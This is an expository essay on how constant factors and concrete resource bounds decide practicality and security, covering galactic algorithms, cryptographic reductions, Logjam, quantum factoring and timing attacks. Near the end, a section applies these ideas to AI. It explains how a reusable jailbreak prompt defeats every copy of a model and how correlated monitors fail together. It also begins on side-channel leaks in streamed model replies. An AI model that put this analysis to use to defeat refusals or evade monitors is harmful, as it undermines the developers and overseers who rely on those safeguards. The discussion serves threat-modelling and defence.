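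Pass's algorithm relies on a way to compute several polynomial products with fewer multiplications. To multiply a polynomial A in the variable z by each of P₁, P₂, …, Pc₊₁, the program multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. When it shifts the results by suitable powers of z and adds them, everything cancels except AP₁ and a shifted copy of APc₊₁. If c is large enough, these two don't overlap, so the program can read off AP₁ and recover the other products by subtraction. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, and the gap between AP₁ and the shifted copy has room for part of one more product.

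The gain is therefore c + 2 outputs for c multiplications, but the polynomials that the program multiplies are slightly longer than the original ones. Repeating the trick in many variables and converting the result into matrix products gives any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

On 24 November, OpenAI released the matching lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page argument as a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent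 for programs that add, subtract and multiply.

The November theorem also gives a bound for each matrix size, which is unusual for a result about exponents. For every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 2 this bound is only three, while the best method takes seven. Markus Bläser's earlier bound of roughly 2.5n² is stronger up to about n = 625.

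### The constant and the rounding errors

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" and its constants "enormous" but gives no number. The parameters in the proof indicate the scale. Even with the most favourable choice, c = 4, the trick has to run in 74 variables before its gains outweigh the losses elsewhere in the construction and the exponent drops just below 3, the exponent of the ordinary method. It then handles about 6⁷⁴/38, or 10⁵⁶, products at once. The algorithm has to cut each matrix into a grid with more than the square of that number of blocks, or 10¹¹², along each side. A construction designed for small sizes might need far fewer, but this one can't run on any physical computer.

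Its predecessors were also unusable. Alman and Yu (2024) note in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* that the asymptotically best methods at the time started from matrices with more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe.

Less is known about numerical stability, or how rounding errors grow during a calculation. Pass's algorithm works with exact integers, so it has no rounding errors, and its intermediate numbers have only on the order of B + log n bits for inputs of B bits. Most scientific software instead rounds numbers to a fixed length. James Demmel, Ioana Dumitriu, Olga Holtz and Robert Kleinberg proved in 2007 that stable algorithms can come arbitrarily close to the best exponent. Their theorem bounds the error relative to the largest entries, so small entries can still be badly wrong, and the error bound has its own constants.

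### Calculating a crossover

Suppose, hypothetically, that somebody found a method that takes 10⁶·n^2.25 operations. The ordinary method takes about 2n³, counting additions. The new method is cheaper when

2n³ > 10⁶·n^2.25, or n^0.75 > 500,000, or n > 500,000^(4/3) ≈ 4 × 10⁷.

At the crossover point, a single matrix with eight bytes per entry takes up about 13 petabytes, enough to fill 13,000 one-terabyte disks. For n = 10,000, the new method would take 500 times as many operations as the old one. The crossover point grows as the 4/3 power of the constant, so a constant of 10⁹ instead of 10⁶ would make it 10,000 times as large.

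The gains beyond the crossover point also arrive slowly. At 16 times the crossover size, the new method is only eight times as fast.

For a real algorithm, the crossover point depends on the machine and the programmer. If every addition and multiplication takes the same time, one step of Strassen's method saves time from about n = 16. In a comment on Lipton's post, Michael Mitzenmacher reported that students who were set the algorithm as homework found crossover points in the tens. Regan quoted a summary of a 2010 study in which even one step often didn't help until matrices had more than 1,000 rows. The students had compared Strassen's method with a simple program, while the study used a highly optimised one. The ordinary method suits modern processors, which can multiply several neighbouring numbers with one instruction and work fastest on data in nearby memory. Another commenter assumed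 that these advantages made the ordinary method ten times as fast, and calculated a crossover point of 155,201, the size at which n^0.1926 reaches 10.

### The simplex method

An algorithm can have a worse growth rate than another and still be the better choice in practice. Linear programming means maximising a quantity, such as a factory's profit, within limits on things like materials and labour. The limits define a many-sided shape, and one of its corners is a best solution. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the quantity as it goes. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes in n dimensions on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. For n = 50, visiting every corner at a million per second takes about 36 years.

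Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). At each step, it cuts the ellipsoid in half and draws a smaller one around the half that contains a solution. In n dimensions, each step is guaranteed to multiply the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(n + 1))), which for n = 1,000 is a reduction of about 0.05%. At this rate, halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction takes about 1.4 million steps and adds one binary digit of accuracy. Each step updates a table of a million numbers. The simplex method usually solves practical problems with 1,000 constraints in a few thousand steps.

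The ellipsoid method counts as feasible in complexity theory and this version of the simplex method counts as infeasible, yet commercial software used the simplex method. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later explained much of its success by proving that one version takes a polynomial number of steps in expectation when the numbers in a problem are changed slightly at random. That explanation doesn't cover an opponent who chooses the exact numbers. If a scheduling service accepts problems from strangers, one of them could tie it up by submitting a Klee–Minty cube.

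### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a single method that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, on every problem whose solutions a computer can check. Factoring is one such problem, because a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

Levin's method runs all programs at once and checks their outputs. A program of L bits gets 1/2ᴸ of the running time, and these shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin's method solves it in about 2ᴸ·t steps and needs no information about which program that is. The factor 2ᴸ doesn't depend on the input, so it is a constant factor in the strict sense.

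For a program of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰. If that program takes a microsecond by itself, Levin's method could need 4 × 10¹⁶ years at the same speed, about three million times the age of the universe. For a program of one kilobyte, the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His method starts from a program that computes the right answers, however slowly, and searches through mathematical proofs for a faster program that provably gives the same answers within a provable time limit. Meanwhile, it runs the best program found so far. If p is any such faster program, with time limit t(x) on input x, the total time is at most

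5·t(x) + d·(time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. When t(x) is easy to compute, the middle term becomes negligible for large inputs.

The search time is now in the constants d and c. The constant d grows exponentially with the length of the program and its time limit, and c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of just 1,000 bits, c is more than 10³⁰¹ steps. The factor of 5 therefore describes the total time only on inputs that would take the fast program roughly 10³⁰¹ steps or more. On any smaller input, the algorithm spends nearly all its time looking for proofs.

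Levin's theorem shows that for problems with checkable solutions there is always a best algorithm up to a constant factor, rather than an endless series of ever better ones. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then Levin's method already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, and anyone could write the program today. According to Lipton, the mathematician Timothy Gowers has said that he wouldn't mind P = NP as long as the algorithm was galactic, which Levin's method would be.

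The theorems give no estimate of how long a system takes on a given task. By the first two premises of the interchangeability argument, a laptop running Levin's method is equivalent to the best possible codebreaking program, since it matches that program's results with constant overhead. The program would be a serious danger to banks and the laptop would not, and the constant is the entire difference between them. A similar constant, set by the choice of programming language, appears in Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

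### When constants shrink

A method may have a large constant only because it was discovered recently. Lipton defends galactic algorithms partly because later improvements or new hardware can make them practical, and because their techniques can lead to other algorithms that people use.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, followed this course. Craig Gentry published the first scheme in 2009. A reader of Lipton's post proposed it as a galactic algorithm in October 2010. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied the same day that an implementation already existed, though it wasn't yet efficient, and Lipton conceded the point. In the largest setting that Gentry and Shai Halevi tested, refreshing the encrypted data so that the calculation could continue took about 30 minutes. By 2016, Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues could do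 such a step in less than a tenth of a second. They used a different scheme, so much of the gain came from new mathematics rather than tuning Gentry's. Estimates of the quantum hardware needed to break common encryption have fallen too.

Anyone who relies on a large constant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach therefore needs a reason to expect the constant to stay large. In matrix multiplication, Strassen's method came into use, but the constants of the Coppersmith–Winograd method and its successors have kept them impractical since 1987. Alman and Yu substantially reduced the leading constant. When an algorithm is built from a formula for multiplying m-by-m matrices, the standard construction gives a constant of order m², while theirs gives one that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m. But m is astronomically large for the methods with the lowest exponents, so they remain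 impractical even with the smaller constant.

The rival method can also improve. According to the summary Regan quoted, the crossover point for Strassen's method had been rising as processors became better suited to ordinary matrix multiplication.

A lower bound for a specific input size is a firmer basis for a forecast than a record of past improvements. By the November theorem, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, compared with a trillion multiplications for the ordinary method. No future algorithm can reduce the ordinary method's count by more than a factor of 2,000, though faster hardware could still reduce the time.

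## Concrete security in cryptography

An encryption scheme is useful if its users can run it in a fraction of a second and attackers can't break it with the time and computers they have. A constant factor in the work needed to run or break it can therefore determine whether a message stays secret. Early theoretical definitions of security left out such factors, but in the 1990s some cryptographers began to use definitions that include them.

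### Two ways to define security

Both kinds of definition start from an attack game, which specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as success. For example, a message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key so that the recipient can detect forgeries. In its attack game, the attacker can request the tags of any messages, and wins by then producing a correct tag for a new message.

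A scheme is asymptotically secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in k, the security parameter (usually the length of the key), has only a negligible chance of breaking it. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed c, it is below 1/kᶜ for all large enough k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰ is not. The definition constrains only large values of k, so a scheme can satisfy it even if anyone can break the scheme instantly for every k up to 10,000, as long as the attacker's chances fall to 2⁻ᵏ after that.

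Concrete security replaces "polynomial" and "negligible" with numbers. A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries (requests for the scheme's output) has an advantage above ε. The advantage is the attacker's chance of winning or, in games that can be won by guessing, how much that chance exceeds the chance of guessing correctly. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, count queries separately from running time because genuine pairs of messages and encryptions are usually harder to get than computing power. For example, an attacker who can rent more processors still can't make a bank send more messages.

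Rogaway (2016) recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that he and Mihir Bellare studied theoretical cryptography at MIT and then went to IBM, where they met practical problems that the theory didn't cover. Much of practical cryptography used block ciphers such as DES, which scramble fixed-length blocks with a fixed-length key. Trying every key breaks such a cipher in constant time (at most 2⁵⁶ attempts for DES, which has a 56-bit key), and "polynomial time" has no meaning for it. Bellare and Rogaway at first concluded that they could prove nothing useful about block ciphers, but then realised that they could leave out the asymptotics and measure the advantage of an attacker with given resources.

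With Joe Kilian, they applied this idea to CBC-MAC, a standard way of computing tags with a block cipher. If an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, their chance of a forgery is at most the insecurity of the cipher plus 2q²m²/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in a block. Rogaway gives the example of a billion one-kilobyte messages with the cipher AES. Since q is about 2³⁰, m is 2⁶ and n is 128, the extra term is 2⁷³/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁵⁵. DES has 64-bit blocks, so each of the same messages is 2⁷ blocks long, and the term is 2⁷⁵/2⁶⁴, or 2,048, which gives no assurance because a probability is never more than 1.

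Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, cites an attack that breaks CBC-MAC after about 2^(n/2) messages, which is 4.3 billion for DES, so the limit for DES isn't just an artefact of the proof. Bellare also considers the objection that anyone who wants numbers can extract them from an asymptotic proof. He agrees, but argues that this view hides the value of finding better reductions. A weak reduction forces users to choose longer keys, which makes the scheme slower.

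Polynomially equivalent definitions of security can give very different guarantees. In one game for encryption, the attacker submits a single pair of messages, receives the encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. In a stricter game, the attacker submits q pairs, receives encryptions of either all the first messages or all the second, and guesses which. Security in the single-pair game implies security in the stricter game, but the attacker's advantage can be up to q times as large, and Bellare and colleagues showed that no better reduction is possible. If the advantage in the single-pair game is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the reduction guarantees only that the advantage with 2³⁰ pairs is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

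### What a loose reduction costs

A typical security proof shows how to turn any attack on a scheme into a solution of some problem that people believe is hard. Suppose the attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the resulting solver takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, defines the tightness gap as

(T′/ε′) / (T/ε).

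If the gap is close to 1, the reduction is tight, and the scheme is about as hard to break as the problem is to solve.

Suppose T′/ε′ is at least 2¹²⁸ for every solver, and the reduction has a gap of 2⁴⁰. Then T/ε is at least 2¹²⁸/2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ for every attack, so a 128-bit assumption gives an 88-bit guarantee. A billion processors, each performing a billion steps a second, would take about ten years to perform 2⁸⁸ steps and about 11 trillion years to perform 2¹²⁸. The proof doesn't exclude an attack with 2⁸⁸ steps, but such an attack may not exist.

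Menezes gives a more extreme example from digital signatures. The only known way to break RSA, a widely used system, is to factor a large number called the modulus. Full-domain hash, one way of signing with RSA, first converts the message into a number about as large as the modulus. The original security proof loses a factor equal to the number of times the attacker computes this conversion. If that number is 2⁶⁰ and RSA itself offers 80 bits of security, the proof guarantees only 20 bits for signatures, or about a million steps. To raise the guarantee to 80 bits, users would need a modulus of at least 4,000 bits instead of 1,024, and signing would take about 60 times as long with ordinary arithmetic. Menezes adds that no one would take seriously a recommendation to use such a large modulus.

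A loss can also remove the guarantee entirely. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by a modulus N, and outputting the last few bits of each result. Distinguishing its output from random bits is provably as hard, asymptotically, as factoring N, provided it outputs only about log₂ n bits per squaring, where n is the number of bits in N. For a 768-bit modulus, this allows nine bits per squaring.

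In 2006, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes put numbers into an explicit version of the theorem. They took a 768-bit modulus, nine bits per squaring, ten million bits of output and an attacker with an advantage of 1%. The minimum attack time the theorem guarantees is the time for factoring, scaled down by the losses in the reduction, minus the reduction's own overhead. This came to −2¹⁹² steps. A negative minimum rules out no attacks, so the theorem guarantees no security at this size. The generator could still be as hard to break as N is to factor, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

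Menezes describes two MAC schemes whose proofs are equally loose, but the looseness reflects a weakness in only one of them. In that scheme, 2²⁰ users each have their own 80-bit key, and an attacker wants to forge a tag for any one of them. The proof relies on guessing in advance which user the attacker will succeed against, so it loses a factor of 2²⁰. This loss corresponds to a real attack. The attacker obtains every user's tag for the same message, then computes that message's tag under 2⁶⁰ different keys. Each trial key has a chance of 2²⁰/2⁸⁰ of belonging to some user, so the attacker can expect about one match with about a millionth of the work needed to find one particular user's key.

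In the other scheme, each pair of users adds a unique public string to every message before computing the tag. The attacker can no longer test one trial key against everybody at once, so the attack fails. The known proof for this scheme still loses the same factor of 2²⁰. A tightness gap is a reason to look for an attack, but the gap alone doesn't show whether one exists.

### The HMAC dispute

In 2012, cryptographers argued publicly about whether a security proof has to cover attacks that exist mathematically but that nobody could ever find. The argument was about HMAC, a message authentication code that protects much of the traffic on the internet. HMAC uses a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short string by repeatedly applying a smaller function f. The original proof from 1996 assumed that attackers couldn't find two messages with the same hash. Researchers found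 such collisions for MD5 in 2005, so the proof no longer applied to HMAC with MD5, although nobody had broken HMAC with MD5 itself.

Bellare (2006), in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, restored the guarantee for NMAC, a closely related scheme with two keys, and extended it to HMAC under further conditions. The main theorem assumes only that f is a pseudorandom function, meaning that an attacker who doesn't know the key can't distinguish its outputs from random ones. The proof converts an attack on NMAC into an attack on f, which needs a pair of messages especially likely to collide. Some pair must be at least as likely to collide as any other, so the proof builds that pair into the attack, a step called coin-fixing. The attack on f is then very fast because it doesn't have to search for the pair, which makes the reduction tighter.

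But f must then resist every fast attack with built-in data, including data that nobody could compute, and Menezes describes one that it can't resist. Suppose f takes a 128-bit key. For any fixed message, the first bit of f's output is 1 for roughly half of the 2¹²⁸ keys, but rarely for exactly half. The imbalance behaves like the distance from the start after a random walk of 2¹²⁸ steps, which is typically about 2⁶⁴ steps, or a fraction 2⁻⁶⁴ of the total. So there is a message for which the bit is 1 with a probability above 1/2 + 2⁻⁶⁴. An attacker who knows this message queries it once and guesses "f" if the bit is 1 and "random" if it is 0.

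This attack has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴ after one step, while trying one key gives an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸. But detecting such a small imbalance by testing keys would require about 2¹²⁸ keys for each candidate message. The attack exists, but finding it would take at least as much work as the key search it is meant to replace.

The difference matters for Bellare's guarantee. Apart from smaller terms, the theorem limits an attacker's advantage against NMAC to q²·m·δ, where q is the number of queries, m is the message length in blocks, and δ is the best advantage that an attack on f can have in about m steps. If trying keys is the best attack, δ is m/2¹²⁸. For messages of 2²⁰ blocks, the limit then reaches 1 at q = 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion queries, which is the figure Bellare had claimed. If δ is instead 2⁻⁶⁴, the limit reaches 1 at q = 2²², or about 4 million queries.

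Koblitz and Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw" in February 2012. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collected the reactions. Bellare objected to the word "flaw". The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell replied that there was no error, because the proof used the non-uniform model, in which an attack may contain any fixed data, even if nobody can find it. Koblitz and Menezes then replaced "flaw" with "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint". Lindell was right that the theorem is correct, but the estimate that accompanied it was mistaken because it combined a proof that allows attacks nobody can find with a figure for the best attack anyone had found.

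There is also a general argument for the non-uniform model. Menezes quotes Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, who wrote in 1990 that the most meaningful proofs are those against the most powerful attackers. A proof against attackers with built-in data also covers ordinary attackers. Menezes replies that such a proof usually needs a stronger assumption as well, and that it is extremely difficult to judge whether that assumption is true.

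Bellare later conceded that the estimates had been over-optimistic, and now states both versions of the result. In the version without coin-fixing, the attack on f takes as long as the original attack on NMAC. *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC* (Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár, 2014) gives another proof that avoids unfindable attacks. It shows that if an attacker's advantage against f is at most ε, their advantage against NMAC is at most roughly m·q·ε. The paper also constructs a function f for which an attack reaches this limit, so nobody can improve the result without a stronger assumption. The attack contradicts an earlier claim by Koblitz and Menezes that the limit was m·ε.

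Koblitz and Menezes (2014), in *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár*, answered that they had corrected their claim before publication and had already proved a very similar result. They also objected to calling the new bound "basically tight". A bound can be the best possible and still lose an enormous factor. For q = 2⁴⁴ queries with messages of m = 2²⁰ blocks, the factor m·q is 2⁶⁴, which would reduce a 128-bit assumption to a 64-bit guarantee.

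The problem extends beyond HMAC. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gives strong evidence that attacks taking far fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps exist against AES and several other systems that cryptographers rate at 128 bits of security. For elliptic-curve systems, the exponent falls by a factor of about 1.5, which would turn 2¹²⁸ into roughly 2⁸⁵. Bernstein and Lange stress that users need not worry, because finding these attacks would take more computation than running the ordinary ones. The standard definitions count only the computation needed to run an attack. Bernstein and Lange recommend counting hardware size as well as time, and requiring an explicit way to construct the attack.

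### Advance computation and shared primes

Some attacks are practical even though they require a lot of computation in advance. In Menezes's example with 2²⁰ users, an attacker can compute 2⁶⁰ tags and store a table of 2⁴⁰ entries before the attack. Finding one of the users' keys then takes only about 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues demonstrated the danger on the internet in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, which introduced the Logjam attack. They examined Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key by sending each other numbers calculated with a public prime. An eavesdropper can recover the key by solving a discrete logarithm problem. Nearly all the computation in the best known method depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and reuse the results for every connection that uses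 the same prime.

| Length of the prime | Work once per prime | Work per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
| 1,024 bits | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

A core-year is the work of one processor core running for a year. The team did the 512-bit computation in about a week by using many cores at once. They could then solve the problem for each connection in about a minute. The figures for longer primes were estimates. Many servers still accepted 512-bit primes because of American export rules from the 1990s, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

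The computation this attack needs per connection depends on how many connections the attacker decrypts. With a 1,024-bit prime, decrypting one connection takes 45 million core-years, but decrypting a billion that share the prime takes an average of about 46 core-days each, because the attacker does most of the work only once per prime. The study estimated that the work for one 1,024-bit prime was within reach of a national government and would expose connections to 18% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. If every server had its own prime, the attacker would have to repeat that work for each server. The algorithm and key length would be the same in both cases, so anyone who compared only these would treat the two sets of servers as equivalent and miss the difference.

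### Security from a polynomial gap

The Logjam attack used a large but feasible computation to break systems that looked asymptotically secure. Conversely, a scheme that fails the asymptotic definition of security can still protect its users. Ralph Merkle devised such a scheme in 1974, when there was no other publicly known way for two strangers to agree on a secret over a channel that others could read.

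Suppose Alice wants to share a key with Bob. She creates N puzzles, each of which takes about N steps to solve and contains a random key and a serial number. She sends all of them to Bob, who picks one at random, solves it and tells Alice the serial number. Both now know the key. An eavesdropper sees the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle contains it, so they have to solve about half the puzzles on average and all of them in the worst case.

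With N = 2³⁰, Alice and Bob each do about 2³⁰ steps of work, and the eavesdropper needs up to 2⁶⁰. At a billion steps a second, Alice and Bob each take about one second, and the eavesdropper takes up to 37 years. Since N² is polynomial in N, the scheme is insecure by the asymptotic definition. It would still protect the time of a meeting next week from an eavesdropper with one computer. An eavesdropper with 1,000 computers would need at most about 13 days, so the key would be a poor choice for a secret that has to last a month.

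Achieving this gap also requires Alice to send a lot of data, about 34 gigabytes if each puzzle takes up 32 bytes. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme of this kind, which uses only an idealised random function, can force an eavesdropper to do more than about the square of the honest users' work. Modern schemes get a much larger gap by assuming that particular mathematical problems are hard.

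With a quantum computer, an eavesdropper could break Merkle's scheme in about as many steps as Alice and Bob need to use it. Grover's search algorithm finds one item among M possibilities in about √M steps, so it reduces the eavesdropper's 2⁶⁰ steps to about 2³⁰. But if each quantum step took a thousand times as long as an ordinary one, the eavesdropper would need about 18 minutes instead of one second, and a message that had to stay secret for only ten minutes would still be safe.

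### Quantum factoring

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. RSA is therefore insecure under an asymptotic definition that allows quantum attackers, yet no quantum computer has factored a 2,048-bit RSA modulus. How soon such an attack becomes possible depends on the constants, above all the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) it needs. Physical qubits are error-prone, so a machine has to combine many of them into each reliable, or logical, qubit.

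Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit modulus in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assumed similar hardware, with an error in about one operation per thousand. The reduction in qubits came from better ways to do the arithmetic and to store idle qubits.

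The number of qubits fell by a factor of 20, but the total qubit-hours barely changed. The 2019 design uses 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. A million qubits running for a full week would use 168 million. The longer running time matters little to an attacker who can't build a machine with 20 million qubits, since a stolen signing key is just as useful a week later.

Two estimates from 2026 went further. In February, researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum put the requirement for a 2,048-bit modulus below 100,000 physical qubits, using more compact error correction that needs connections between distant qubits. In March, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect Bitcoin and many other systems in minutes. They withheld the details of their circuits but published a cryptographic proof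 that the circuits exist. The researchers have written these circuits down, which nobody has done for the attacks in the HMAC dispute.

For ordinary computers, a 256-bit elliptic curve is harder to break than RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus: the curve has about 128 bits of security and RSA has 112. Shor's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, reverses the order because the computation it needs depends mainly on the length of the numbers involved, and the curve's numbers are much shorter. Which of two systems is more secure can therefore depend on the attacker's hardware.

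Longer RSA keys don't help much either. With ordinary arithmetic, doubling the length of the modulus makes Shor's algorithm take about eight times as many operations, but the legitimate user's decryption also takes about eight times as long. The practical answer is to switch to schemes that quantum computers aren't known to break. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, ask whether this work is moving quickly enough, and note that the first international workshop on such schemes took place in 2006, twelve years after Shor's result.

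In 2024, the American standards agency NIST proposed to phase out 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve systems after 2035. In March 2026, Google set 2029 as the deadline for its own migration, citing progress in hardware and error correction as well as the lower estimates for factoring. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, set the same deadline in April.

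A deadline also depends on how long the data must stay secret, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. According to an inequality from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some secrets will leak if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration takes and z is the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and migration takes five, a quantum computer that arrives in 24 years comes a year too early.

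### What carries over to AI

Anyone who claims that an AI system resists misuse can state the attacker's resources as cryptographers do, with separate figures for computing time, queries and preparation. The limit on one resource can disappear suddenly while the limit on another remains. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can limit each customer to 1,000 queries a day. Once somebody steals the model and runs it on their own machines, only their computing power limits the number of queries.

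The effort spent on preparation matters because many people use copies of the same model. Suppose an attacker spends a month finding a prompt that defeats a model's refusals. If a million customers have the same model, the prompt may work on every copy, much as one computation exposed every server that shared a prime. A test that measures how long it takes to defeat one copy would then greatly overstate how long it takes to defeat the next.

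The attack games are harder to transfer to AI. A computer can check whether a forged tag is correct, and cryptographers agree that a correct one is a forgery. There is no comparable test for whether an AI's advice was harmful or whether its plan served its user. Two laboratories could report the same success rate for attacks on their models but define success differently, so how informative a bound on ε is depends on the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

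AI developers also have no equivalent of a longer key. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in AES raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, about 40% more work for the user, but multiplies the number of keys an attacker has to try by 2¹²⁸. Adding monitors to an AI system would bring a similar gain if their errors were independent. Three monitors that each miss 1% of attacks would then together miss only one in a million. But monitors trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. If one attack in a thousand fools all of them, adding more won't reduce the failure rate below that.

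Cryptographers can also trust an assumption more the longer people fail to refute it. AES became a standard in 2001 and hasn't changed since, so every year of failed attacks is evidence about the cipher people use today. A developer may replace a leading AI model after only a few months, and failed attacks on the old model are much weaker evidence about the new one.

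## Running time as part of behaviour: leaks, deadlines and delay

In cryptographers' attack games, attackers see a scheme's outputs but usually not how long a computer takes to produce them. Real attackers can often time the computer too, so a program can implement a secure scheme correctly and still leak its key. A list of inputs and outputs also doesn't show whether an answer arrives in time to be useful, or whether a machine that depends on it stays under control.

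Suppose the program in an electronic lock checks an eight-digit code one digit at a time and shows "wrong" at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right digit. A thief who can measure the difference can find the digits one by one, with at most 80 guesses instead of up to 100 million. Another program always compares all eight digits before it answers. It gives the same answers as the first and can take eight times as long, but it is safer because its timing reveals nothing about the code.

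### Keys that leak through timing

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that timing measurements can reveal an entire cryptographic key. RSA and Diffie–Hellman both raise numbers to a secret power. A simple method works through the binary digits of the secret exponent, squaring a number at every digit and performing an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved, so an attacker who knows the inputs and the design can estimate how much time each possible value of the next digit would have added to each computation. Subtracting the estimates for the right value tends to leave less variation among the measured times than subtracting those for the wrong value. The attacker keeps the value that leaves less variation and moves on to the next digit.

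The attack can work even when running times differ very little. On a 120-megahertz PC, one operation with a 256-bit exponent took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.235 milliseconds, or 0.06%. With 250 measurements, the right guess left less variation than a wrong one in 88% of comparisons. An attacker can also notice mistakes, because after a wrong digit the later estimates no longer match the measurements. Not counting work spent on wrong guesses, the attacker needs only about four times as many operations as the victim performs, although there are 2²⁵⁶ possible exponents. The attack doesn't require solving the hard problem on which the system's security rests, so even a perfectly tight security proof gives no protection against it.

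Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 measurements break a system whose times vary by about 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays that vary by a second raises this to ten million, which is more than most attackers could collect but far fewer than cryptographic standards usually require. A better defence is to multiply each input by a secret random number beforehand and correct the result afterwards, so the attacker doesn't know which numbers the computer is working with. This adds about four multiplications to an operation that took about 352 in the test, an overhead of roughly 1%.

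The most direct defence is to make every operation take the same time. Kocher warned that this would be slow, because every operation must take as long as the slowest one, and hard to achieve, because compilers and memory caches introduce unintended timing variations. Cryptographic programmers now try to write "constant-time" code, in which neither the choice of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secrets. Unlike a constant-time algorithm in complexity theory, this code can take longer for a longer message, provided that its running time doesn't depend on the key.

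*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which such care wasn't enough. Kyber is an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST has standardised a version of it. The official reference code had no branches or memory accesses that depended on secrets, but it did divide secret numbers by 3,329. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, often replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. But GCC, a widely used compiler, generally keeps the division when asked to produce a smaller program, and on many processors how long a division takes depends on the number being divided.

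On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobbyist computer, the team recovered the secret key within two to four hours in all ten attempts. A related weakness exposed a microcontroller's key within four minutes, also in all ten attempts. Maintainers have since fixed the affected software.

The same Kyber source code could compile to a leaking version or a safe one depending on a single compiler setting, and both versions would return identical outputs. A programmer who compiled the code with the usual settings and inspected the result would have found a multiplication instead of a division and reasonably concluded that the code was safe. Bernstein and colleagues adapted a checking tool to flag division instructions and ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations, where it found further potential leaks. They did not cover the related problem that multiplication also takes a variable amount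 of time on some small processors.

### What streamed replies reveal

Language models can leak information in a similar way. Many services send a reply as the model writes it, one or a few tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Encryption hides the text but adds only a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so anyone watching the connection can work out how long each piece is. They can also see when it arrives.

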